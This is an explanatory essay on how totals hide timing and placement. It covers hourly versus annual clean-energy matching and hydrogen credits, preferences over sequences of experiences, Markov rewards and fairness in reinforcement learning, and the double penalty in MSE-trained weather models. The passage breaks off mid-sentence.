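The annual score stays the same when supply or demand moves from one hour of the year to another. Some versions of the hourly score also give credit for the clean share of the electricity a company draws from the grid, as the model in *On the means, costs, and system-level impacts of 24/7 carbon-free energy procurement* (2024) does. With that credit, if the grid is 40 per cent clean at night, the company in the last row scores 40 per cent without buying anything more. Google reported an hourly score of 66 per cent for 2024.

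### When a mismatch raises emissions

A tonne of carbon dioxide does the same damage whether a power station emits it at noon or at midnight, so whether a mismatch does harm depends on what the rest of the grid does. If the company uses its 100 MWh at night, and the gas plants that supply it emit about 0.4 tonnes per MWh, its demand adds about 40 tonnes. The amount of emissions the solar farm avoids can vary.

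| What the solar farm changes at noon | Emissions avoided | Net effect |
|---|---|---|
| Gas plants burn less | 40 tonnes | 0 |
| Other solar farms have to switch off | 0 | +40 tonnes |
| Nothing, because someone would have built it anyway | 0 | +40 tonnes |

The company is 100 per cent renewable by the annual count in every row. Timing explains the difference between the first two rows but not the result in the third, where the purchase had no effect. Most of the debate about annual matching is over how common the third case is.

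### Hydrogen from grid electricity

The best-known modelling concerns hydrogen, which producers can make by splitting water in machines called electrolysers. Making a kilogram this way takes about 50 kilowatt-hours, so using gas-fired electricity emits about 20 kg of carbon dioxide, twice as much as the usual method of making hydrogen from natural gas. In 2022 the US Congress created a tax credit for clean hydrogen, worth up to $3 a kilogram if emissions per kilogram are below 0.45 kg and at least $0.60 if they are below 4 kg. The law did not specify how a producer connected to the grid should show that its electricity was clean.

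Ricks, Xu and Jenkins (2022), in *Minimizing emissions from grid-based hydrogen production in the United States*, compared several possible rules. Their model approximates how a competitive market would build, run and close power plants in the western United States up to 2030. They added one gigawatt of electrolysers to each of six zones in turn and compared the whole grid's emissions with those in a run without hydrogen. Under each matching rule, producers had to buy from new clean plants in their own zone.

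With no matching rule, each kilogram of hydrogen added more than 10 kg of carbon dioxide in every zone, and nearly 40 kg in Wyoming and Colorado. Annual and weekly matching hardly reduced these emissions. Producers bought large amounts of the cheapest local wind or solar power and ran their electrolysers almost all year round, but their purchases almost never changed the overall mix of plants built on the grid. Federal subsidies had already made wind and solar so profitable that the model built far more than state laws required, so producers could claim the output of plants that would have existed anyway, at almost no extra cost. Old coal and gas plants supplied much of the extra electricity.

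Hourly matching did better than every alternative, often by a wide margin, and in several cases brought the added emissions close to zero. It typically raised the cost of hydrogen by $0 to $1 a kilogram. The increase was smallest where producers could buy geothermal power, which is available around the clock.

Yet hourly matching did not always work. In Wyoming and Colorado, hydrogen producers took some of the best wind sites, and the model kept coal plants open rather than build wind farms on worse sites. The rule also lost all its effect when Ricks and colleagues let producers count existing clean plants. A nuclear plant that runs all night can match a producer's demand in every hour of the night, but if it would have run anyway, other plants still have to meet the new demand.

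The tax credit caused much of the trouble. At $3 a kilogram, an electrolyser's operator can pay up to $60 per MWh for electricity and still break even on running costs, so the electrolyser keeps running when coal and gas plants set the price. When Ricks and colleagues cut the revenue to $1 a kilogram, the break-even price fell to $20. The electrolysers then ran only when cheap renewable or nuclear power was available, and emissions were very low even without a matching rule.

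### Companies that buy clean power around the clock

The Princeton group found much the same for ordinary corporate buyers. In *System-level Impacts of Voluntary Carbon-free Electricity Procurement Strategies*, Xu, Ricks and colleagues modelled companies in the western United States that matched their demand with new local plants. Annual matching had zero or nearly zero long-run effect on emissions, while hourly matching reduced them significantly. Utility Dive reported that hourly matching could also cost over $20 more per MWh.

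That result depends on a surplus of certificates. In ESIG's webinar *System-Level Impacts of Voluntary Carbon-Free Electricity Procurement Strategies* (2023), the researchers said that eligible plants in their model supplied 43 per cent of the region's demand, while state laws required about 34 per cent. With that surplus, one more buyer doesn't raise the certificate price enough to get new plants built. If companies bought enough certificates to use up the surplus, annual matching should start to have an effect. The researchers had not tested in much depth how the result would change if clean energy became more expensive.

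Google favours hourly matching and, according to Princeton's Andlinger Center, worked with the group on its early research into round-the-clock purchasing. But *System Effects of 24/7 Carbon-Free Electricity Procurement*, from EPRI, a research institute that serves the power industry, used a different model and also found that annual matching reduces emissions less than hourly matching.

These are all models, though. The US Environmental Protection Agency (2025) argues that such models have important limitations that affect how far we should trust the conclusion that whole classes of voluntary purchases achieve nothing. This is hard to settle with data because nobody can observe the grid that would have existed without the purchases.

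### Do clean projects compete with each other?

Some modellers have found that annual matching works well enough, the main example being a study of Germany and the Netherlands by Zeyen and colleagues. According to *Electrolyzers Bidding in Electricity Markets under Green Hydrogen Regulations and Uncertainty* (2025), the study found that annual or monthly matching could keep emissions below those of hydrogen from natural gas, depending on the mix of power plants and how flexibly the electrolysers run.

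*Clean electricity procurement for electrolytic hydrogen* (Giovanniello, Cybulsky and colleagues, 2023) traced the disagreement to one modelling choice. Suppose a grid would get ten solar farms without any hydrogen production, and a hydrogen producer needs the output of three.

Zeyen and colleagues first let the model build the ten farms, fixed them in place, and then added the hydrogen producer, which had to build three more, so the grid ends up with thirteen. Ricks and colleagues let the model plan everything at once. The producer can then sign contracts with three of the original ten, and since the other customers may not find it worthwhile to build replacements, the grid can end up with ten farms and more demand. In both cases, the producer has bought three new farms and matches its annual use exactly. Giovanniello and colleagues call the first approach "non-compete" and the second "compete".

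They then ran both versions on the Texas and Florida grids, starting with the power plants that existed in 2021 and requiring a constant supply of hydrogen. Under annual matching, hydrogen added almost no emissions in the non-compete version. In the compete version, electrolysers that ran constantly caused more emissions than making hydrogen from natural gas. Adding hydrogen storage, so that the electrolysers could pause when power was scarce, reduced these emissions, but not enough for the hydrogen to qualify for even the smallest tax credit. Hourly matching gave low or negative emissions in nearly every case in both versions. Emissions can be negative because a company that buys enough clean power to cover its worst hours has more than it needs in other hours, and the surplus displaces fossil power.

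Neither assumption is right everywhere. Regulators can check whether a plant is new, which is all the compete version requires, but they can't check whether someone would have built it anyway. A strong renewable energy law can make that second check unnecessary. When Giovanniello and colleagues modelled a requirement that renewables supply 60 per cent of all other demand in Texas, annual matching with flexible electrolysers led to negative emissions even in the compete version, because other customers could no longer give up their share of renewables. At 80 per cent, annual and hourly matching led to similar emissions.

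The law has an effect only if it requires more clean power than the market would build without it. Texas has a renewable energy target, but wind power exceeded it long ago, so the target no longer has any effect. The 34 per cent that western states required in the Princeton model was also too low to matter. This supports the Princeton assumption for those grids, at least while subsidies or falling costs keep clean supply above what the law requires.

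Giovanniello and colleagues nevertheless thought that near-term conditions were closer to the non-compete version. They proposed annual matching at first, then hourly matching as hydrogen production grows, and finally no hourly rule once the grid is very clean. They also warned that models can be too optimistic about hourly matching. It requires more wind, solar and batteries than annual matching to make the same amount of hydrogen, so if long queues for grid connections limit construction, it may displace more of the projects meant to supply other users.

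### Counting avoided emissions

The hourly score has a blind spot of its own. It treats an uncovered hour on a coal-heavy grid exactly like an uncovered hour on a grid full of hydropower. The main rival to hourly matching instead weights each unit of electricity by the emissions it causes or avoids, as a location-specific tax does for flood damage. In the version that Ricks and colleagues tested, a buyer's account balances if

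Σ (dₜ − gₜ) mₜ ≤ 0,

where mₜ is the marginal emissions rate, the amount by which the grid's emissions would rise if demand went up by one unit in that hour. If the rate is 0.4 tonnes at night and 0.1 at noon, a company that uses 100 MWh at night has to buy 400 MWh of noon solar power to cancel its 40 tonnes. If it can buy on a coal grid where the rate is 0.8, 50 MWh is enough.

Supporters like this kind of accounting because buyers can spend their money where it cuts the most carbon, even if they have no offices or factories there. The Emissions First Partnership, which Amazon and Meta helped to found, has promoted it since 2022. WattTime, a non-profit that calculates marginal emissions rates, explains the competing proposals in its guide *GHG Protocol Scope 2 Revision*.

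In the hydrogen model, however, it did no better than annual matching. The marginal rate describes how existing plants respond to a little more demand this hour, and it is probably the right number for deciding when to charge a battery. But a buyer can't use it to determine whether a solar farm would have existed without the contract. In the third row of the earlier table, where someone would have built the farm anyway, the buyer still gets credit for 40 tonnes that the purchase did not avoid.

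This is not quite a fair test of counting avoided emissions, because producers in those runs had to buy in their own zone. The strongest argument for the method is that companies could pay for projects on dirty grids where little would otherwise get built. Whether they would choose those projects, or cheap ones that would have been built anyway, depends on how strictly someone checks.

Hourly matching faces the same difficulty, as the test with existing plants showed. Its advantage in these models seems to come largely from making buyers pay for technologies that few investors would build on cost alone, such as batteries and geothermal plants. A buyer who needs clean power at 3 a.m. is therefore more likely to get new capacity built. That advantage should shrink if these technologies become cheap enough for the market to build them anyway.

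### The accounting rules in late 2026

Most large companies follow rules from the Greenhouse Gas Protocol, a non-profit standard-setter. Its 2015 guidance on purchased electricity, known as "Scope 2", requires two emissions figures. One uses the average emissions of the local grid. The other, the market-based figure, accounts for the company's contracts and certificates and is the one that annual matching can reduce to zero.

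In October 2025 the Protocol proposed that large organisations match their contracts to their use hour by hour, and buy only from plants that could plausibly deliver power to them. Smaller organisations, which are the majority, could have kept annual matching. Companies without hourly data could have used a standard load profile (a typical daily pattern of demand). That would make the rule easier to follow, but a company using the profile would see no improvement in its score if it moved its work from midnight to noon.

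Google already tracks its clean energy by the hour with time-stamped certificates (Stauffer, 2026, *A smarter way to track and buy clean energy*). Many energy modellers, including Ricks and Jenkins, support the proposal to require hourly matching and would go further by limiting claims to newer plants. Companies including Apple, Amazon and Schneider Electric want hourly matching to be optional, arguing that a strict rule would discourage long contracts for new projects.

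GHG Protocol's *Scope 2 Public Consultation Feedback Summary* (2026) covers nearly 1,100 responses from 56 countries and reports low support for the hourly rule, especially among companies and industry groups. Companies, industry groups and consultants sent 62 per cent of the survey responses, and many of them would have to pay for compliance, so the count is little evidence of whether the rule would cut emissions. Trellis' *GHG Protocol adjusts standards update timelines* reports that, according to the Protocol's chief executive, Tim Mohin, a plurality of respondents wanted a more rigorous standard but disagreed about its form.

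The summary describes two theories of how corporate purchases reduce emissions. In the first, strict rules on time, place and newness direct money to plants that the grid lacks. In the second, simple annual rules attract more buyers, whose money speeds up construction everywhere. The second theory holds only if certificates are worth enough to affect what developers build, and in the Princeton models they were not.

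In July 2026 the Protocol's standards board discussed using two separate market-based figures to accommodate both theories. The minutes, GHG Protocol's *Independent Standard Board* (2026), record a large majority for developing this idea in a non-binding straw poll. The board has not decided whether companies must report both figures. If both are optional, a company with a poor hourly score can publish only the annual one. Avoided emissions would go into another statement, and the Protocol has told companies not to subtract them from their other figures in the meantime.

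None of this will take effect soon. The Protocol is merging its corporate standards with those of the International Organization for Standardization, and plans to hold the next consultation in the second quarter of 2027 and publish in the fourth quarter of 2028 (GHG Protocol, 2026). The Science Based Targets initiative, which approves companies' climate targets, has moved sooner. Its new standards will require major electricity users to disclose how well their supply matches their use by the hour, according to *New climate standards could expose gaps in corporate '100% renewable' tariffs* (Wright, 2026).

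American and European regulators both set rules for hydrogen that tighten over time. The US Treasury's final rules for the hydrogen tax credit, issued in January 2025, allowed annual matching until the end of 2029 and required hourly matching from 2030. In July 2025 Congress brought forward the credit's deadline, so a plant must begin construction before 2028 to qualify. The European Union's rules, as adopted in 2023, required monthly matching until the end of 2029 and hourly matching after that.

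This resembles Giovanniello and colleagues' phased plan, except that here the switch happens on a set date. In their model, the safety of annual matching depends on whether other customers will still build their own clean plants, and that can differ between neighbouring grids in the same year.

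## Sums over time: pain, lives and reinforcement-learning rewards

An annual electricity total doesn't record whether a company used its power at noon or at midnight, and a sum of momentary feelings ignores timing in the same way. If someone's well-being over three days is 1, 2 and 3, the sum is 6, and it is still 6 if the days run 3, 2, 1. Economists and reinforcement-learning researchers often discount such sums, which means that they give later moments less weight:

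V = Σₜ δᵗuₜ,

where uₜ is well-being at time t, counted from 0, and δ is a discount factor between 0 and 1. With δ = 0.9, the rising sequence is worth 1 + 1.8 + 2.43 = 5.23 and the falling one 3 + 1.8 + 0.81 = 5.61. Discounting breaks the tie, but always in favour of having the best first. Loewenstein and Prelec (1993), in *Preferences for Sequences of Outcomes*, point out how odd this is. It implies that people should want their health and standard of living to get worse over time, if the lifetime total is the same. Many people report the opposite preference.

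### Dinners, lobsters and an abrasive aunt

Loewenstein and Prelec asked 95 Harvard students whether they would prefer a free dinner at a fancy French restaurant or a local Greek one, and 82 chose the French. Of these, 80 per cent wanted it in one month rather than two. But when offered both dinners, a month apart, 57 per cent put the French one second. At least 37 per cent must therefore have wanted the French dinner earlier when it was the only one and later when there were two. No fixed weights on the months can fit both answers, because the first requires the earlier month to weigh more than the later one and the second requires the opposite.

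The preference for improvement was strongest when the events were close together. Visitors to a Chicago museum had to schedule one weekend with friends and another with an irritating aunt. Ninety per cent put the aunt first when the weekends were consecutive, but only 52 per cent did when they were 26 weeks apart.

A further experiment is hard to reconcile with any weighted sum, even one that gives later moments more weight. Another group of 51 visitors chose between a French dinner on the first of five Saturdays and one on the third, with the other evenings at home, and 88 per cent chose the third. When Loewenstein and Prelec added a lobster dinner on the fifth Saturday to both options, the share choosing the third Saturday for the French dinner fell to 49 per cent. In a weighted sum the lobster adds the same amount to both options, so it can't change which is better. The visitors seem to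 have wanted their treats spread out.

Loewenstein and Prelec proposed a formula that allows for both motives. Let U be the total over n periods, and let

dₜ = (t/n)U − (u₁ + … + uₜ),

which is how far the sequence at time t lags behind a perfectly even one. The value of the sequence is then

U + β Σ dₜ + σ Σ |dₜ|.

For the sequence 1, 2, 3, the lags are 1, 1 and 0. For 3, 2, 1, they are −1, −1 and 0, so a positive β gives the rising sequence a higher value. A negative σ lowers the value of any sequence that is not evenly spread. Suppose an evening at home is worth 0, the French dinner 1 and the lobster 2, with β = 0.1 and σ = −0.2.

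| French dinner | Value without lobster | Value with lobster on the fifth Saturday |
|---|---|---|
| First Saturday | 0.40 | 2.64 |
| Third Saturday | 0.76 | 2.60 |

The formula reproduces the reversal, though with two adjustable parameters it has some freedom to do so.

Results for money are less consistent. According to *Cumulative Weighing of Time in Intertemporal Tradeoffs*, two studies found a strong preference for payments that fall over time. In those studies, college students saw tables of small sums with no stated source. In an earlier study that found a preference for rising payments, museum visitors saw charts of large sums described as wages or rent. Nobody knows which difference matters most, but people like rising sequences more when the money is wages, perhaps because they expect wages to rise. People also have a good practical reason to want money early, because they can save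 it, which they can't do with a French dinner.

### A longer pain with a better ending

In the best-known experiment on how people judge a stretch of time, Kahneman, Fredrickson and colleagues (1993, *When More Pain Is Preferred to Less*) had 32 male students hold one hand in 14°C water for 60 seconds. In a separate trial, the students held the other hand in 14°C water for 60 seconds and kept it there for another 30 while the water warmed to about 15°C, which most of them still found unpleasant. After each trial they spent seven minutes on a personality questionnaire. They expected a third trial, and when asked which of the two they would repeat, 22 of the 32 chose the longer one.

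The students reported their discomfort on a dial from 0 to 14. It was about 8.4 after 60 seconds in both trials, then fell by an average of 2.7 during the long trial's extra half-minute. Of the 21 students whose discomfort fell by at least two points, 17 chose the long trial. The other 11 split almost evenly. In a replication without the dial, 24 of 37 people chose the long trial.

The long trial contains all the pain of the short one plus more, so choosing it is more than a preference about order. Kahneman and colleagues explain the choice with what is now called the peak-end rule, which says that people judge an episode by roughly the average of its worst moment and its last. In an earlier study, people looked at discomfort ratings that someone had supposedly given every five minutes. They judged the series 2, 5, 8, 4 much less bad than 2, 5, 8, although adding the 4 raises the sum from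 15 to 19. The average of peak and end falls from 8 to 6.

Later work mostly supports using the peak-end rule to predict how people rate past experiences. A 2022 meta-analysis by Alaybek, Dalal and colleagues, *All's well that ends (and peaks) well?*, found a large and robust peak-end effect, stronger than the effects of duration or trend. But it was only about as strong as the effect of the overall average, which ignores order just as a sum does. The evidence that people neglect duration is therefore better than the evidence that they care about order. The rule may also not hold for small pleasures. *No Peak-End Rule for Simple Positive Experiences Observed in Children and Adults* (2019) reports three experiments with 988 people aged 2 to 97, who were no less satisfied with a good gift followed by a lesser one than with the good gift alone.

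Doctors face the practical question of whether to act on the rule, because they can sometimes make a painful procedure end more gently by prolonging it. The patient then suffers more in total but remembers the procedure as less bad. *More pain or less?* (Broome, 1996) treats this as a moral problem, but it is also a choice of objective. A hospital would prolong the procedure if it wanted to minimise patients' later ratings of the pain, but would stop as soon as it could if it wanted to minimise total discomfort.

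### Velleman's two lives

Some philosophers think we are right to care about the order of events when judging a whole life. Velleman (1991) argues for this view in four steps in *Well-Being and Time*.

1. Two lives can contain the same moments of well-being in opposite orders. One goes from a deprived childhood to success and a peaceful retirement, and the other from a blissful childhood to disaster and a miserable old age.
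2. It is reasonable to think that the improving life is better. Velleman doesn't need everyone to agree, only to accept that someone could sensibly think so.
3. This judgment doesn't depend on a hidden assumption that adults feel joy and misery more intensely than children, which would make the totals unequal after all.
4. If a life's value were the sum of its moments, the two lives would have to be equally good, and the judgment would be ruled out from the start.

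So a life's value need not equal the sum of its well-being over time. Velleman adds that if it did, every happy year would raise the lowest value the life could end up with. Few people think of happy years this way when they read the opening chapters of a biography.

Velleman thinks the trend is only part of what matters. A politician who had to choose between ten successful years in his thirties and ten in his fifties, knowing nothing else about his life, would probably be indifferent. He would care whether the success was the culmination of his earlier struggles or came before a collapse. Years of struggle might end in an election victory or in a lottery win that let him retire. Even if he were equally well off at every moment in both cases, the victory would redeem the struggle, while the lottery win would make it pointless.

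If that is right, no formula that uses only amounts of well-being and their order, including Loewenstein and Prelec's, can capture the value of a life. The two versions of the politician's life have the same amounts in the same order, so any such formula would value them equally.

### The case for temporal neutrality

The opposing view is temporal neutrality, the principle that the timing of a good moment does not in itself affect how much it adds to a life. Its defenders include Henry Sidgwick, who also held that one person's good matters no more than another's. They can accept that people prefer things to improve over time and still deny that the order itself has value.

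One explanation is that order affects later moments. People who have lost a career or a reputation often suffer from the loss, while people who expect things to improve have something to look forward to. These feelings affect well-being when they occur, so a complete sum would include them. Dorsey (2015), in *The Significance of a Life's Shape*, doubts that this is enough. He compares O. J. Simpson, who went from football fame to prison, with an invented woman who went from prison to a celebrated coaching career. Dorsey thinks her life would have something good about it that Simpson's lacks, even if Simpson never thought about his past. But he argues that the best explanation of this need not conflict with temporal neutrality.

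*It's Not the Slope that Matters* offers a different explanation. It imagines two versions of Benjamin Button, the character who ages backwards. One has 2, 5, 10, 15 and 20 units of well-being in successive stages of life, and the other has the same amounts in reverse, so each has 52 in total. At any point in the middle, the improving Button has more to look forward to and has already lived through the worst. People reasonably want both, but wanting them is different from wanting an upward slope. Suppose the declining Button, after stages worth 20, 15 and 10, could have 15 and 20 next instead of 5 and 2. He should accept. His well-being would then follow a V shape, and his life would be better because its total would be 80 instead of 52.

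This explains why someone halfway through life would rather be the improving Button. It works less well for a preference formed at the start, when both lives have 52 units ahead and nothing behind. Anyone who still prefers the rising life at that point cares about something besides the amount of good ahead. The same is true of the museum visitors, who had all their dinners ahead of them whichever order they chose.

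A person might also prefer improvement by mistake, as Kahneman and colleagues believe happened in the cold-water experiment. Most of the students said afterwards that the long trial had caused less discomfort overall, which was false. On average they knew that it had lasted longer, but they hardly considered this when choosing between the trials.

Different tests would tell these explanations apart.

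| Explanation | Test | Result that would support it |
|---|---|---|
| Order matters in itself | Make all moments equal, including hopes and regrets | People still prefer improvement |
| Order changes later moments | Make all moments equal, including hopes and regrets | The preference disappears |
| Memory misleads people | Show them the moment-by-moment record before they choose | The preference disappears |

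Kahneman and colleagues doubted that the students would have kept their hands in the warming water if someone had offered them a towel after 60 seconds. Offering the towel would have been a good test of the memory explanation, but they didn't report trying it. Memory can't directly explain the choices about dinners, because the dinners hadn't happened yet, but anticipation can. Putting the French restaurant last gives people another month to look forward to it, a pleasure the surveys didn't measure.

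Even a preference based on memory isn't always an error, because memories can hurt. *Discounting past experience and the utility of memory* reports an experiment in which 33 per cent of 89 people preferred ten hours of pain that they would forget to one hour that they would remember. The single hour was preferred by 47 per cent, and the rest were indifferent. Nobody can run the most important test on whole lives, so philosophers can only stipulate that two lives have equally good moments and ask which is better. Readers may not manage to imagine a ruined man who feels no worse for having once been famous.

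### What a reward function can't express

Reinforcement-learning systems also learn to maximise a sum over time, in this case a sum of rewards, usually discounted. In the standard set-up, the designer writes a reward function that gives a number for the current state and the action the system takes in it. Researchers call such a reward Markov, meaning that earlier history affects it only through the current state.

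*On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (Abel, Dabney and colleagues, 2021) proves that some tasks have no Markov reward. Its simplest example has two states and two actions, and the system must use each action in exactly one state. This is a fairness problem if the states are Monday and Tuesday and the actions are giving that day's doughnut to Alice or to Bob.

Suppose choosing Alice earns a reward of a on Monday and c on Tuesday, while choosing Bob earns b on Monday and d on Tuesday. The fair schedules earn a + d (Alice, then Bob) and b + c (Bob, then Alice). The unfair ones earn a + c and b + d. Each pair adds up to a + b + c + d, so the fair schedules can't both earn more than both unfair ones. This still holds with discounting, which multiplies c and d by the same factor.

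A designer who accepts a fixed schedule can avoid the problem by rewarding Alice's doughnut on Monday and Bob's on Tuesday. This fails if something outside the system's control determines who eats on Monday, because the right choice on Tuesday then depends on what happened. Weighted sums fail for the lobster dinners for a similar reason, because the value of one event depends on another but the formula counts each one separately.

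These tasks aren't rare. Abel and colleagues drew sets of acceptable behaviours at random in small environments, and in nearly every setting they tried, some of these sets had no suitable reward. They also provide an efficient algorithm that finds a suitable reward or reports that none exists. *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* (2024) works out exactly when such rewards can express three practical kinds of task, including tasks with several objectives and tasks that require caution about risk.

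The designer can fix this by including the relevant history in the state. Splitting Tuesday into "Tuesday, Alice ate yesterday" and "Tuesday, Bob ate yesterday" adds one state and lets the designer give a reward of 1 for choosing whoever missed out. Both fair schedules then earn 1, and both unfair ones earn 0.

### Fairness with a memory

Suppose that a system hands out four doughnuts, one at a time, and earns a reward of 1 for each.

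| Who gets each doughnut | Total reward | Smaller share at the end | Smaller share, added up after each doughnut |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alice, Bob, Alice, Bob | 4 | 2 | 4 |
| Alice, Alice, Bob, Bob | 4 | 2 | 3 |
| Alice, Alice, Alice, Alice | 4 | 0 | 0 |

The total is 4 whether the two take turns or Alice gets everything. If Alice sits slightly closer and the system gets a small penalty for distance, it will learn to give her all four doughnuts. Scoring the smaller share at the end prevents that, but it still gives the first two rows the same score, much as a two-year income total doesn't show which year was bad. Checking after every doughnut distinguishes all three rows.

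*Remembering to Be Fair* (Alamdari, Klassen and colleagues, 2023) defines long-term, periodic and anytime fairness for any number of people. Long-term fairness is judged only at the end, periodic fairness at regular intervals, and anytime fairness at every step. The paper introduces the problem with 80,000 vaccines for two countries. One plan sends 20,000 a month to country A for two months, then 20,000 a month to country B for two months. The other sends 10,000 a month to each for four months. Each country gets 40,000 either way. The first plan is cheaper, but people in B wait two months for their first dose, and some may fall ill in the meantime.

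A system needs memory to follow any of these standards, and how much it needs depends on what it has to remember. Alamdari and colleagues give the example of handing out 24 doughnuts to three children. There are 3²⁴, or about 282 billion, possible complete histories of who got each doughnut. If only the number of doughnuts per child matters, the system can keep a tally instead, and there are 2,925 possible tallies over the whole process. A tally doesn't record order, so a designer who cares whether a child got two in a row has to make the system store more.

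Larger memories slow down learning because the system has to try out its options in more situations. Alamdari and colleagues' algorithm, FairQCM, reduces this slowdown by using each real step to generate imagined ones, such as the same handover with a different tally. It needed less experience than methods that learned from the entire history or used a neural network as memory.

Tallies still grow if the process never ends. Kumar and Yeoh (2025), in *Past-Discounting is Key for Learning Markovian Fairness with Long Horizons*, propose that the system should gradually forget. Each person's remembered benefit is

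Zₜ = γZₜ₋₁ + uₜ,

where uₜ is what the person receives now and γ is between 0 and 1. If nobody can receive more than 1 per step, Z never exceeds 1/(1 − γ), which is 10 for γ = 0.9. Recorded to the nearest tenth, that makes about 100 levels per person and 10,000 combinations for two people, however long the process runs. With perfect memory, 1,000 steps require about 10,000 levels each and 100 million combinations. In their experiments, a system that discounted the past learned fair behaviour, while one with perfect memory failed as the time horizon grew.

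The comparison is somewhat unfair to perfect memory, because a rule that always helps whoever is behind has to remember only the gap between Alice and Bob, which stays small as long as the rule works. The problem is harder to avoid with many people, or with a standard that depends on more than gaps.

Forgetting also changes what the system treats as fair. Kumar and Yeoh imagine that Alice takes part alone for ten steps before Bob joins. If each step has one doughnut and the system helps whoever has less in memory, a system with perfect recall gives Bob the next ten. A system that forgets with γ = 0.9 gives him only the next five. After that they take turns, and Alice stays five or six ahead permanently. Her lead may be fair, since she took nothing from Bob by being there first. It would be harder to defend if Bob had been there all along and the system had ignored him.

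Kumar and Yeoh support discounting partly with psychological evidence that people care less about distant events and forgive old wrongs. That is a reason to expect people to accept such a system, but the cold-water experiment shows the risk of copying human memory into an objective without asking whether this serves the people concerned.

Choosing what a system remembers does not determine whose shares to compare. *Fairness-Aware Reinforcement Learning (FAReL)* (2025) describes a framework that records individuals and groups, computes several fairness measures over time, and shows decision-makers how much performance they would give up for each. In tests on hiring and fraud detection, neither fairness between groups nor fairness between individuals guaranteed the other. If Alice and Bob belong to different pairs of friends and take turns getting every doughnut, the two pairs receive equal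 shares even though Alice's friend and Bob's friend get nothing.

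## Weather forecasting models trained on point-by-point error

Reinforcement-learning systems learn from rewards added up over time, while many machine-learning weather models learn from errors added up over places. Developers divide the map into a grid of cells and train the model on decades of past weather, adjusting it to lower a number they call the loss. A simple and common choice is the mean squared error,

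MSE = (1/n) Σᵢ (fᵢ − yᵢ)²,

where fᵢ is the forecast for cell i, such as its rainfall, yᵢ is what happened there, and n is the number of cells. On a globe, cells near the poles are smaller and get less weight.

The MSE stays the same when errors move between cells of equal weight. If a rainfall forecast for four cells in a row has errors of 2, 2, −2 and −2 mm, the MSE is 4, and it is still 4 if the errors are 2, −2, 2 and −2 mm. The difference matters to someone managing a river fed by the first two cells, because the errors there add up to 4 mm in the first case and cancel out in the second.

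### The double penalty

Suppose that 10 mm of rain falls on the middle cell of a five-cell strip and the other cells stay dry.

| Forecast (mm) | Description | MSE |
|---|---|---|
| 0, 0, 10, 0, 0 | Correct | 0 |
| 0, 0, 0, 10, 0 | Storm one cell off | 40 |
| 0, 0, 0, 0, 10 | Storm two cells off | 40 |
| 0, 0, 0, 0, 0 | No storm | 20 |
| 2, 2, 2, 2, 2 | Drizzle everywhere | 16 |

A forecast that misplaces the storm adds 100 to the sum of squared errors in the cell where the rain fell and another 100 in the cell where the forecast put it. Meteorologists call this the double penalty. A forecast of no storm has only the first error, so it scores better than a near miss. The near miss scores no better than a forecast that puts the storm two cells away. The drizzle forecast scores best of the four wrong forecasts, although it looks least like the real weather.

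### Why the best forecast is an average

Nobody knows in advance exactly where a storm will go, so the best a model can do is minimise its expected error. Let Y be the uncertain rainfall in one cell and m its average over all possible outcomes. For any forecast f,

E(f − Y)² = (f − m)² + E(Y − m)².

The last term doesn't depend on the forecast, so the best choice is f = m. This holds in every cell, so the best map is the average of all possible maps.

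If the storm is equally likely to hit the second, third or fourth cell, the average map is 0, 3.3, 3.3, 3.3, 0. Its expected MSE is 13.3, compared with 20 for forecasting no storm and 26.7 for forecasting a storm in the middle cell. But none of the outcomes has 3.3 mm of rain anywhere. If streets flood at 8 mm, a flood is certain somewhere on the strip, but the average map doesn't show one. The average is still the right forecast for someone who only wants the expected rainfall at home.

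Subich, Husain and colleagues (2025), in *Fixing the Double Penalty in Data-Driven Weather Forecasting*, work out how much smoothing gives the lowest error. If real weather has a standard deviation of 1, the forecast has a standard deviation of s, and the correlation between them is ρ, the expected MSE is

s² + 1 − 2sρ,

which is lowest when s = ρ. With a correlation of 0.5, a forecast that varies as much as real weather scores 1, no better than predicting the long-run average every day. Halving its variation improves the score to 0.75. Small weather patterns are generally harder to predict than large ones, especially many days ahead, so they lose the most.

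### The first generation of models

In 2023, three machine-learning models called GraphCast, FourCastNet and Pangu-Weather matched or beat the physics-based forecasts of the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF) up to ten days ahead. But their maps were too smooth. GraphCast's grid cells were about 28 km wide at the equator, yet its five-day forecasts had lost a quarter of the real variation in patterns with a wavelength of about 1,250 km. Five days before Hurricane Ian in 2022, it could place the storm to within about 125 km but made it unrealistically weak.

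*Learning to Advect* (2026) reports that GraphCast and Pangu-Weather smooth their forecasts by close to the amount that minimises mean squared error. *The Recipe Matters More Than the Kitchen* (2026) attributes most of the forecasts' missing detail to the loss function rather than the design of the networks.

ECMWF stopped running its experimental versions of these models when it upgraded its own systems on 12 May 2026. Some of the blurring remains in the centre's own single-forecast model. According to ECMWF's *Known AIFS Single forecasting issues*, training on the MSE makes that model too smooth at scales below 1,000 km, and the model underestimates the strongest winds around cyclones. *Implementation of AIFS v2*, by Clare, Hahner and colleagues, reports that the latest version is less smooth in some respects, but that the gains in realism did not translate directly into better scores.

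### Giving credit for near misses

One remedy is to compare neighbourhoods instead of single cells. The most widely used score of this kind is the fractions skill score. The analyst chooses a rainfall threshold and a neighbourhood size, then works out what share of the cells around each point is above the threshold. If pᵢ is this share in the forecast and qᵢ is the share in reality, the score is

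FSS = 1 − Σᵢ (pᵢ − qᵢ)² / (Σᵢ pᵢ² + Σᵢ qᵢ²).

It runs from 0 to 1, and higher is better. The table gives its values for the five-cell strip, with a threshold of 5 mm and everything beyond the ends treated as dry.

| Forecast | One-cell neighbourhoods | Three-cell neighbourhoods |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 1 | 1 |
| Storm one cell off | 0 | 0.67 |
| Storm two cells off | 0 | 0.40 |
| No storm | 0 | 0 |
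| Drizzle everywhere | 0 | 0 |

With three-cell neighbourhoods, the score puts the forecasts in a sensible order. But it has faults, which Antonio (2026) works out mathematically in *Investigating How the Fractions Skill Score and Brier Divergence Skill Score Reflect Forecast Error*. In many situations, a forecast can score higher by predicting rain over too large an area. For example, suppose the forecast and real shares are unrelated, and each has a standard deviation equal to the real average share. By Antonio's formula, over-predicting the average by 73 per cent then raises the score from 0.50 to 0.58. Analysts can avoid this by comparing, say, the wettest 5 per cent of cells in each map, which makes the two areas equal. Forecasts that are somewhat too uniform still have an advantage, so the score reduces the double penalty without removing it.

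### Separating strength from position

Subich and colleagues changed the loss itself. A map can be written as a sum of waves of different lengths, much as a sound can be written as a sum of pure tones. For each wavelength, let a be the strength of the waves in the forecast, b their strength in reality, and c the correlation between the two patterns, which is 1 if they line up perfectly. Apart from a scaling factor, the MSE is then

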